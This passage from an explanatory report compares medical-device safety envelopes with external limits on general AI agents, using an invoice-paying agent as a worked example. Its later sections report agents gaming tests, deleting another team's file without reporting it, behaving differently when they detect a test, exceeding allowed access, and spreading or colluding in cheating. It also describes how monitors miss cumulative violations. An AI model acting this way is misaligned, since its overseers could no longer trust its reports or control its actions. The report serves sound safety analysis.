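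Patients get improvements sooner, but there is a risk because the regulator judges the test before anyone has seen the new version. Accepting that risk seems reasonable for retraining a forecaster while the dose caps stay fixed, but it would be much harder to justify if the plan let the software change the caps.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, manufacturers of higher-risk devices hire a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check whether devices meet EU law. No EU agency approves devices as FDA does. The Medical Device Regulation puts a treatment device in class III, the strictest class, if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the patient's management, and it gives closed-loop systems as an example. The United States, by contrast, has moved insulin controllers down to class II.

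The practical difference is smaller than the difference in labels, because the American special controls still require clinical data. Under the European rules, too, the manufacturer proposes the dose limits and justifies them through risk management. The notified body then writes an assessment of the technical file. RAPS's *MDCG guidance addresses NB assessments of technical documentation under MDR* reports on recent European guidance about what that assessment must contain. More consistent assessment reports should help authorities compare how different notified bodies judge similar evidence.

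In the EU, a change that could affect the safety or performance of a class III device needs the notified body's approval. The EU's AI Act has a provision similar to a change control plan. If a high-risk AI system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification. An AI-based medical device is generally high-risk under the Act if a notified body has to assess it. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. The provision doesn't replace the Medical Device Regulation, so a manufacturer can't assume that a plan FDA has accepted will also be valid in Europe.

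The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Under legislation from 2023, manufacturers can sell devices in Great Britain until June 2030 if the devices meet the EU regulation, so many insulin systems reach British patients based on a European assessment. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. Since June 2025, Great Britain has had stricter requirements for monitoring devices after sale, including faster reporting of serious incidents.

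MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* sets out five principles that the agency wrote with FDA and Health Canada. Under these principles, a plan should be limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users, and maintained throughout the product's life. The principles are guidance, so they don't by themselves let a manufacturer skip a review that British law requires. IMDRF warns that some countries may not accept these plans. A company that sells worldwide could therefore have an updated controller in one country and the older version in another.

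In October 2026, British and American officials were still discussing rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### What recalls reveal

Approval can't catch every fault. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research finding that more than a third of high-risk treatment devices approved over the past decade later had a serious recall, and that no consistent features would have identified them in advance. This isn't the recall rate for insulin controllers, which are now mostly class II (moderate risk) in the United States. Patients don't always have to return a recalled device, since the manufacturer may be able to correct the software.

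Three recent cases involved automated insulin systems or sensors that can send them data. In each case, something other than the automatic dose calculation failed.

The first concerned Omnipod 5's Android app. In late 2023, Insulet warned that the app could ignore a decimal point if the user typed it first when changing a bolus. Someone who typed ".5" could therefore request 5 units, ten times what they intended. If one unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL, the extra 4.5 units would lower it by 225 mg/dL. The envelope depended on the software receiving the number the user meant. A maximum bolus setting of 3 units would have blocked this dose, but a setting of 10 would have allowed it. The user could also catch the error on the confirmation screen if they read it carefully.

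In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of the iPhone app that connects to its t:slim X2 pump, which runs Control-IQ. A fault made the app crash and restart repeatedly. This caused constant communication with the pump, which drained its battery, so the pump could shut down earlier than expected and stop delivering insulin. FDA listed 224 reported injuries and no deaths as of mid-April. The designers had assumed that a phone app used mainly for display and convenience couldn't stop the pump. A test that only cut the connection would have missed the fault, because the problem was too much communication. The pump had a low-battery alarm, but the user still needed time and a charger to recharge it.

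In the third case, Abbott warned in November 2025 that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings for long periods. It traced the problem to one production line and estimated that about three million sensors in the United States were affected. Abbott had received 736 reports worldwide of serious harm that might be connected with the fault, including 57 in the United States, and reports of seven deaths, none in the United States. These figures cover everyone who used the sensors, so they don't show how many of the reports involved an automatic pump.

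An automatic pump responds to falsely low readings by withholding insulin, which can lead to ketoacidosis if the error lasts for hours. The envelope was set on the assumption that sensors sold to patients would be as accurate as those in the approval study. A production fault can make this false without any change to the controller or the patient. Timers that restart insulin and occasional fingerstick tests give some protection. A cap on the maximum dose would not help, because the pump is already delivering too little.

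Monitoring after approval has to detect such faults from scattered reports. A patient with a faulty sensor may call the sensor's maker, while the company that wrote the controller sees only that its software stopped insulin for several hours. The event logs and the plan for sharing complaints are therefore important. For insulin controllers, FDA can also require manufacturers to collect data after sale to look for rare injuries. Voluntary reports alone can't establish how common an injury is, because many cases go unreported and the number of people using the device at the time may be uncertain. Logs from every pump could show how often delivery stopped, but identifying which patients were harmed would still require medical records.

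## Which parts of the practice can be used for general AI agents?

A general AI agent uses software tools to carry out open-ended tasks with little supervision. Most parts of a medical operating envelope restrict what the controller does, regardless of why it does it, so engineers can adapt those parts for an agent without understanding how it reasons. They have to derive the numerical limits from the new task.

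### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small company gives an agent access to its email, accounts and bank. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, checks them and pays about ten a day, averaging $1,200 each. The table shows this agent's equivalent of each part of the envelope, with hypothetical figures.

| Component | In a medical device | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a single action | Maximum bolus | $5,000, or whatever remains on the purchase order if that is less |
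| Cumulative limit | Insulin on board | Enough left for payroll once pending payments clear, and at most $20,000 in any 24 hours |
| Rate limit | PEEP rises by at most 1 cmH2O every six minutes | Five payments an hour |
| Entrance criteria | Body weight or daily insulin dose | Purchase order, delivery record, and bank details that match the supplier's file |
| Fallback mode | Preset infusion rate | Start no new payments, keep the queue, alert the accountant |
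| Event log | Dose commands and confirmations | Payment orders, bank confirmations, and each refusal with its reason |
| Specifications for connected tools | Sensor accuracy | Maximum error rate for reading invoices, and a bank connection that rejects duplicate orders |

The cumulative limit works like the subtraction of insulin on board. If $B$ is the bank balance, $R$ the reserve for payroll and $P$ the payments that the company has ordered but that haven't left the account, the agent may spend at most

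$\max(0,\ B - R - P)$

With $100,000 in the bank, $60,000 reserved for payroll and $32,000 in pending payments, the agent can spend $8,000. If it ignored the pending payments, it would calculate that $40,000 was available, and spending that much would leave the company $32,000 short on payday. The company's ledger can record pending payments, $P$, exactly, whereas a pump has to estimate active insulin. But if someone pays a supplier by hand and doesn't record it, the agent will miss that payment, just as a pump misses insulin that its user injects with a syringe.

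The limits also have to cover the time before anyone notices a fault. Suppose the agent starts paying fraudulent invoices at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody checks until 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later. With only the $5,000 cap and the hourly limit, it could pay out $1.55 million. The 24-hour limit reduces that to $60,000. Blocking payments at weekends would reduce it further, and would cause little disruption if few invoices fall due then.

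If the connection drops before the bank confirms a payment, the agent should count the payment as sent, just as an insulin controller should count an unconfirmed dose as delivered. Stopping the agent is usually safer than stopping a ventilator, but a missed insurance premium could leave the company uninsured, so the handover to the accountant should list urgent payments first.

The tool that reads invoices is the agent's sensor. If it misses a decimal point, $1,250.00 becomes $125,000, which the cap blocks. But $45.00 becomes $4,500, which is under the cap, so the agent also needs to compare the amount with the purchase order.

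### Rules that run outside the model

Researchers have built several systems that enforce rules like these on agents based on large language models. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent calls the payment tool (trigger) and the amount exceeds $5,000 (condition), the software asks the accountant to confirm (response). The software checks each action before it happens, as a shield does for a learned controller. In the paper's tests, such rules prevented unsafe actions by coding agents in more than 90% of cases.

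*Agentao* (2026) describes software that allows a tool call, refuses it or asks a person. The software can apply absolute bans before ordinary rules, so that a broad permission doesn't override the bans. *ActGov* (2026) first restricts the agent to the tools its task requires, then checks each call against further rules. Under *ActGov*, the invoice agent would have no access to a tool for changing suppliers' bank details.

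*NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policy into fixed checks that accept facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the model's own claims. If the agent writes that the accountant has approved a payment, the checks don't count that as approval. This protects the company when an invoice contains text designed to mislead the model, although a tool can still return false information.

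Fixed checks also add little delay or computation. *NOMOS* compares them with PolicyGuard, which has a language model read the whole conversation before each action that changes something. In 250 simulated airline conversations, PolicyGuard made 347 extra model calls and lengthened the average run by 74%. The fixed checks took microseconds and needed no model calls.

But *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a rule enforced by software can give the same answer every time and still be wrong or incomplete. If the company set only the $5,000 cap, a fraudster could split a $24,000 invoice into five of $4,800, and every payment would pass. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tracks each request through the whole workflow, which could help catch such sequences, but it relies on a language model that can make mistakes. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines fixed checks with a model's estimate of whether an action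 complies with the policy. This division suits invoices, because software can compare account numbers exactly, but deciding whether "consulting services" matches what the company ordered takes judgement.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, also includes firm boundaries. Under the October 2026 version, models should serve what people value within those boundaries and subject to human oversight. Such guidance can apply to situations that no payment rule covers. But a model that has learned to respect a boundary may still cross it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes a company's reliance on instructions to the model as "Pretty Please" enforcement, and recommends hard limits wherever the policy is precise enough.

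### What physicians' scores can limit

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, applies elicitation to general models. For 5,000 conversations about health, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging a model's answer, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Another model checks which criteria the answer meets. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available. When physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, they agreed roughly 55–75% of the time, depending on the category.

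The score can rank models but can't serve as a safety limit. Suppose the positive criteria for one conversation total 20 points, and recommending a dangerous dose loses 8 points. An answer that meets every positive criterion but recommends the dangerous dose scores 12/20, or 60%. A safe but incomplete answer that earns 10 points scores 50%. The Glycemia Risk Index has the same weakness. Developers could instead treat the most serious negative criteria as failures regardless of the rest of the score. Even then, HealthBench would only test what a model writes, and an agent that can order drugs also needs limits on its orders.

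### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a system that falls between a medical device and a general agent. The company Doctronic uses conversational AI to question patients and decide whether to renew their prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for such trials. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The service started in January 2026.

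The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of permitted drugs had 192 entries. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic left out all injectable drugs for safety. That excludes insulin, but the list includes glipizide and glimepiride, diabetes tablets that can also cause dangerously low glucose.

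The Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, were removed from the list. Both had passed the first review. Deleting a drug from a list is quick and easy to check, whereas retraining a model to avoid it would require new tests.

To meet the entrance criteria, patients must verify their identity and photograph the label of their current medicine. The system then checks Surescripts, a network that carries US prescription records, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It also asks patients about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests.

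However, patients may not know their test results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether renewal should require access to the patient's health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, lists better access to records among the improvements to the pilot.

Under the original agreement, the system gains authority in three phases:

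| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The Office later tightened the first step by requiring each group of medicines to reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance. The Office still has to approve the move. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of blood-pressure tablets could have advanced blood thinners that no physician had reviewed.

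Even if 250 prescriptions contained no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, by the $3/n$ rule used for patient trials. A group can also contain drugs with different risks. The original list puts aspirin in the same class as the stronger blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so if the groups follow those classes, most of the 250 prescriptions could be for aspirin.

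### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the first five months of results as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| The system's decision | Requests | Physicians' view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 appropriate, 65 needed more information |
| Refer to a physician | 280 | 193 appropriate, 87 overcautious |

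A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of the 720 recommended renewals, leaving about 22 in which neither did. This figure is biased in the system's favor, because the second review could only raise it. A fairer test would also send a sample of the approved renewals to a second physician.

The state's presentation reports that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This is a better comparison, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish it. But the reviewers worked from the information the system had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it had not asked about. They were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent evaluation.

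The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to use independently, and that a refill request can be an opportunity to notice that a patient is getting worse. This is a strong objection to moving beyond the first phase on those rates alone. Tracking what happens to patients after renewals, including whether they later need hospital treatment, would provide better evidence.

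According to the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers found potential weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system, but the Office says that hard stops prevent it from dispensing controlled substances. The Office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. Physicians were approving every prescription, so the lack of reported incidents is little evidence of how the system would perform alone. The system was still in the first phase after seven months.

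### Who agreed to the limits

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The board and the Office have since set up a joint working group. Involving the board earlier would have been better, since it might have objected to a drug or an entrance check before the first patient used the system.

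In later phases, the pilot also allows prescriptions to be issued under the name of a physician who may not have seen them first. The state agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber, but patients can still sue. The Office requires companies to insure themselves against such claims or cover the cost, which reduces the risk of the physician becoming a "liability sink".

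Utah can waive only its own rules, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The state's review therefore matters more than it would for an insulin controller, which FDA assesses before sale.

### From renewals to new treatment

In autumn 2026, Utah went further and let an AI system issue first prescriptions. Nolla Health's app treats mild or moderate acne in adults with creams and other topical medicines. The system can only choose from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, they review prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them. After that, they review weekly samples.

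These numbers are smaller than Doctronic's even though the system makes a bigger decision. That is defensible because a poor choice of acne cream usually does limited, reversible harm. The Office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Insulin limits follow the same principle.

ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, has a more ambitious programme called ADVOCATE, which aims to build AI agents that manage cardiovascular disease. If such an agent could change doses, a list of permitted drugs would no longer be enough. A blood-pressure drug can take weeks to have its full effect, so the agent would also need a limit that accounts for recent dose increases, much as an insulin pump accounts for insulin on board. Doctronic's system avoids this problem because it never changes a dose.

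### Which lessons have the best support

Of these practices, enforcing limits outside the learned part has the strongest case. The penalty added to the AI Clinician left most of its hazardous choices in place, while a correctly written check can block every action that breaks a definite rule. Evidence from agents also supports external limits, although most of it comes from simulations and benchmarks.

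There is also good support for approving a system for a stated use instead of in general. Medtronic needed a new clearance to add people with type 2 diabetes, and Utah's agreements each cover one company, one product and a defined set of tasks. The main threat to this practice is gradual expansion. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, warns that companies may change a tool significantly after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said that the company could tune its system to approve more renewals, because physicians judged some referrals overcautious. The tuned system would differ from the one physicians reviewed, so Doctronic should repeat at least part of that review.

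Widening authority in steps is probably right, but the evidence is less direct, because none of the trials described here compared a staged release with an immediate one. The argument is mainly statistical, and it depends on what the agent did in each step. After 12 working weeks, the invoice agent would have made about 600 payments. If none was seriously wrong, the company could be fairly confident that the rate of serious errors was below 0.5% for similar invoices. But if nearly all the payments were under $2,000, they would be poor evidence for raising the cap to $10,000. The accountant should first approve a series of larger payments one by one, as Utah's physicians do with each group of medicines.

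### Do narrow limits remove the value?

One objection to these limits is that people want a general agent because it can handle work that nobody described in advance. If the company restricts its agent to known suppliers and matching purchase orders, ordinary payment software might do the job more cheaply. Caution can also create extra work for people. In Utah, physicians thought that about 87 of every 1,000 requests had gone to them unnecessarily.

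One response is that a company can put the tightest limits on the few tools whose effects are hard to reverse. The invoice agent can still read contracts, find a missing delivery record, work out why a total is wrong and draft a reply to the supplier. None of these tasks moves money, and ordinary payment software can't do most of them. Sending the reply needs some limits too, since an email can commit the company to a purchase or reveal private information.

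Limits can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small fixed checks before tool calls improved both safety and task success. The benchmark scored the final state of a database, so an agent could fail a task by making a forbidden change, and blocking that change could prevent the failure. A badly chosen rule would block legitimate work, but the company could use the log of refusals to find the rule and relax it.

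This reply works well for an agent that handles invoices, because most of its useful work happens before the payment. It is weaker for an agent that mainly changes live software, because almost every useful action could also do damage.

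## Where does the comparison with general AI agents fail?

Medical envelopes depend on facts about bodies and drugs as well as on good engineering. They rest on six assumptions:

1. A few measured variables track the harm.
2. The device acts through one channel, which engineers can bound.
3. A credible model predicts what each action will do.
4. Experts broadly agree on what counts as harm.
5. The device has a tolerable fallback when automatic control ends.
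6. The controller doesn't reason about its tests.

None of these is completely true of medical devices. General agents satisfy some of them fairly well and others hardly at all.

### Measuring the harm

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave in safety tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one test in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. It did well as measured by free disk space, but that measure doesn't cover the harm to the other team's work.

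Medicine also relies on indirect measures, which can be misleading. In the 2000 trial of breath sizes, patients given large breaths had better blood oxygen at first, but more of them died. Researchers could discover the mistake because deaths are easy to count, and because lungs are similar enough for one trial to change the treatment of many patients. A general agent's tasks can be as different as clearing disk space and negotiating a lease. Each task needs its own measure, and usually nobody has checked whether that measure predicts harm.

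An agent may also be able to change the measurement itself. An insulin controller can affect the glucose reading only by changing the patient's glucose, but a coding agent can sometimes edit the test that scores its code. In Gray Swan's tests, this counts as a form of reward hacking, which means passing a check without properly doing the task.

This assumption holds when a measure records the loss directly and the agent can't alter it, as with the bank's own record of an account balance. Goals such as well-written code or fair treatment of customers have no comparable measure.

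### A dose cap and a list of forbidden actions

A cap on a dose and a list of forbidden actions can look like the same kind of limit, but they permit very different sets of actions:

$A_{\text{cap}} = \{u : 0 \le u \le u_{\max}\} \qquad A_{\text{list}} = \{a : a \notin F\}$

Here $u$ is a dose, $a$ is any action the agent can take, and $F$ is the list of forbidden actions. The cap blocks every dose above $u_{\max}$, even if nobody anticipated it, whereas the list blocks only the actions that someone thought to include.

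For example, a company might forbid its agent to delete customer records. The agent could still erase the data by overwriting each record with blanks, or by moving the records to a folder that empties itself every night. If the company forbade those two actions as well, there would still be other ways to destroy the data. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) studies a similar problem with written instructions by testing whether a prompt can prevent exploits that its writer didn't anticipate.

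A list of permitted actions is closer to a dose cap, because the software blocks anything that isn't on the list. Utah's list of renewable drugs works this way. But the software still checks each action separately, and a combination of permitted actions may cause harm.

### When every step is permitted

Consider an accounting agent whose company lets it share summaries with outside consultants but forbids it to send them individual customers' invoices. The agent takes three steps:

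| Step | Why the software permits it |
|---|---|
| Read the customers' invoices | The agent needs them to do the accounts |
| Copy 500 rows into a file called "summary" | The agent may create files |
| Email "summary" to a consultant | The agent may send summaries to consultants |

Each step passes its check, yet the consultant receives 500 customers' invoices. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls this a cumulative violation, which software can recognise only by relating an action to earlier events. It proposes a monitor that records where each file came from, so that it can detect raw invoice rows in the attachment before the email is sent, whatever the file's name.

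Insulin doses that are each permitted can combine to cause harm, and so can an agent's actions. Every dose adds to the same total, which a pump can track as insulin on board, but an agent's actions have no common unit. With 200 kinds of action, there are 8 million possible three-step sequences, and engineers can't reduce them to one number that rises towards a limit.

Even a complete record of one run is sometimes not enough to detect a violation. Suppose a hospital's agent sends a research group a list of admission dates and full postcodes, without names. The next day, in a separate run, it sends the same group a mailing list with names and postcodes. Each run follows the rules, but the group can now work out who was in hospital. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that, for one class of violation that exists only between runs, a monitor detects nothing if it examines runs one at a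 time and never flags a compliant run, because each run is compliant by itself. The paper also reports that a live agent broke an overall policy on consent through individually permitted actions in 22 of 60 runs.

Engineers can respond by restricting the agent's tools so that its actions have a quantity to limit, much like a dose. If an agent can affect the outside world only through a payment tool that accepts an amount and an approved supplier, a cap and a running total work much as they do in a pump. In the hospital example, a tool that returns only the number of admissions in each region would remove most of the danger, and a log shared between runs could catch some of the rest.

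This works only if the other channels are actually closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, agents used their internet access against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened access, added live monitoring and then resumed most of its evaluations.

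A bounded channel is therefore possible for an agent with a few tools that accept numbers or fixed choices, but mostly impossible for one with a web browser and a command line, because those allow almost any action.

### Predicting the effects

The propofol researchers could calculate a safe set because they had models of how patients respond. Nobody has comparable models for most of what a general agent does.

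An agent that manages a company's cash might delay a $20,000 payment by two weeks, which saves about $38 at 5% interest. The supplier might not notice, might demand payment in advance from then on, or might sell its last spare parts to someone else. People also adapt to the agent. Once suppliers discover that it pays whoever complains most, they will complain more. A patient's insulin sensitivity also changes, but not in an attempt to exploit the dosing rule.

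Medical models are far from perfect, and the 2008 insulin simulator, for example, missed many episodes of low glucose. For some tasks, engineers who build agents have something better than any virtual patient, because they can copy the system the agent will change. They can run a database update on the copy first and count the altered records. If an update meant for 40 customers changes 40,000, a simple check can stop it before it reaches the real database.

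A copy of a system doesn't include the customers or the other teams that use its data. Prediction is therefore often more reliable than in medicine for effects inside a system that engineers can copy, but much less reliable for effects that depend on how people react. For those effects, the designer can't calculate a safe set and has to cap the possible loss or restrict the agent to actions that someone can undo.

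### Agreeing on what counts as harm

It can be hard to say whether an agent did anything wrong, as an apparent case of cheating at chess shows. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model played against a strong chess program. The instructions described the game as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. After Hoang added a definition of the model's own ability as its own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of the next five games.

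Five games is a small sample, but the change is so large that it probably isn't due to chance. A vague instruction seems to have caused at least some of the apparent cheating. The lack of disclosure is weak evidence against that innocent explanation, since a player who thinks a tool is allowed may see no reason to mention it.

Researchers who collect incidents don't rate them on a common scale either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, catalogues 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. It scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a larger collection of users' reports from Reward Hacking in the Wild, rates the damage instead. If an agent made a harmless unauthorised change and hid it, the case would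 rate as serious on METR's scales but minor on the damage scale. The clinicians who built the glucose error grids often disagreed about boundaries, but they were all rating the danger to the patient.

When doctors disagree about limits, they disagree about the best treatment for one patient whom everyone is trying to help. Intensive care specialists still disagree about oxygen targets, for example, and clinicians took one of the AI Clinician's "hazardous" actions in more than half of the relevant decisions. A general agent often acts for one person in a dealing with another. If a landlord's agent raises the rent by 15%, the landlord may be delighted and the tenant may have to move, so averaging their ratings wouldn't produce a sensible limit on rent increases.

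Experts could probably agree on a core set of serious harms, such as permanent loss of data, payments to fraudsters and disclosure of medical records. The surveys and panels used in medicine would work well for setting limits on these harms. For conflicts of interest like the landlord's, the limit has to come from law, contracts or negotiation between the people affected.

### Stopping safely

Stopping is often a safer fallback for an agent than for a medical device. An agent that stops halfway through a market report leaves it unfinished, whereas a ventilator that stops can kill the patient within minutes. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) studies quitting as a safety measure for agents. The main drawback it describes is that a more cautious agent may be safer but less helpful.

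Stopping in the middle of a task can still cause harm. An agent might be moving 10,000 customer accounts to a new system and stop after 6,000. Staff will then find some customers missing from each system. Database software can often prevent this by applying all of a set of changes or none, but it can't recall any emails the agent has already sent to the first 6,000 customers.

A fallback is also useless if a single action does all the damage. Of the 3,607 user reports in Reward Hacking in the Wild, a language model rated 79% as involving no real damage or only a recoverable loss, and 3.4% as involving irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about an agent that failed than one that worked, so these figures can't show how often agents cause harm. They do suggest that most failures are recoverable. In the 121 reports rated irreversible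 or critical, only a check before the action could have helped.

The assumption of a tolerable fallback applies to general AI agents better than the other five. Engineers have to identify the irreversible steps in advance and require confirmation before each one.

### Agents that recognise a test

A PID controller gives the same dose for the same inputs in a supervised trial and in a patient's bedroom. Testers can't assume that a general agent will be this consistent, because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

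Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the model would be more careful in ordinary use, less careful or about the same.

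The statistics behind approval assume that test runs are a fair sample of later use. By the $3/n$ rule, 3,000 runs without a serious error would exclude an error rate above 0.1%. But if the agent takes more care when it suspects a test, the rate in use could be 1% and the runs would not show it. A model can also mistake real use for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model treated real people as part of a simulation.

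Medical trials have a milder version of this problem. Nurses and patients may take more care when researchers are watching, which is one reason regulators keep collecting reports after approval. Companies can do the same for agents by comparing logs from real work with test results. This check may become less reliable, though. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Hard limits work regardless of what the agent believes. A $5,000 cap blocks a $6,000 payment whether or not the agent suspects a test, provided that the cap runs outside the model and the agent can't change it. So the case for external limits still holds, but good behaviour in tests before release is weaker evidence for an agent than for a pump.

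### Cheating that differs between models

FDA can let a new insulin controller rely partly on an older one's clearance because both have to meet the same requirements. Results from one agent are a poor guide to another. In Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, models worked through 25 scenarios, and the tracker reports the average share of runs in which each one cheated. The table shows some of the results, several of them from Faisal's report:

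| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate of cheating is almost 80 times the lowest. Small differences mean less, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But large differences matter to a company that wants to replace the model inside an approved agent, because the rate of cheating could rise from 1% to 50% even if the tools, permissions and instructions stayed the same.

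A buyer can't estimate the cheating rate from a model's general ability either. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that AISI found no link between a model's capability and how readily it cheated, and that the researchers suspect that training methods explain the differences. Each new model therefore needs its own tests, even a newer version from the same developer. Even a low rate can mean frequent cheating. If 0.8% held in ordinary work, which these scenarios can't establish, an agent that completed 1,000 tasks a day would cheat on about eight of them.

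### Cheating that spreads between agents

Insulin pumps can run on the same ward without changing one another's dosing rules, so the FDA can approve a design without considering what neighbouring pumps do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that agents that read one another's work don't have this independence.

The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents from six leading models. Each agent had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could only submit code that failed or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. In the main setup, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. The model and the rule against cheating were the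 same in both cases.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop agents that saw it from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one in the record cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that the record also shows them how to cheat. An agent that has failed the faulty test can see code that passes it. A company could reduce this risk by removing rejected work from the shared record instead of only labelling it.

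Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in a separate experiment with teams, where 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

The findings are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating therefore doesn't always spread, but testing a single agent can't show whether it will.

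An envelope can partly allow for this by treating other agents' visible work as a condition of use. Testers would then have to give the agent a shared record that includes accepted cheats before approving it for teamwork. A company that approves an agent only to work alone also has to enforce that condition. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity test, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

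### Would aviation or automated driving fit better?

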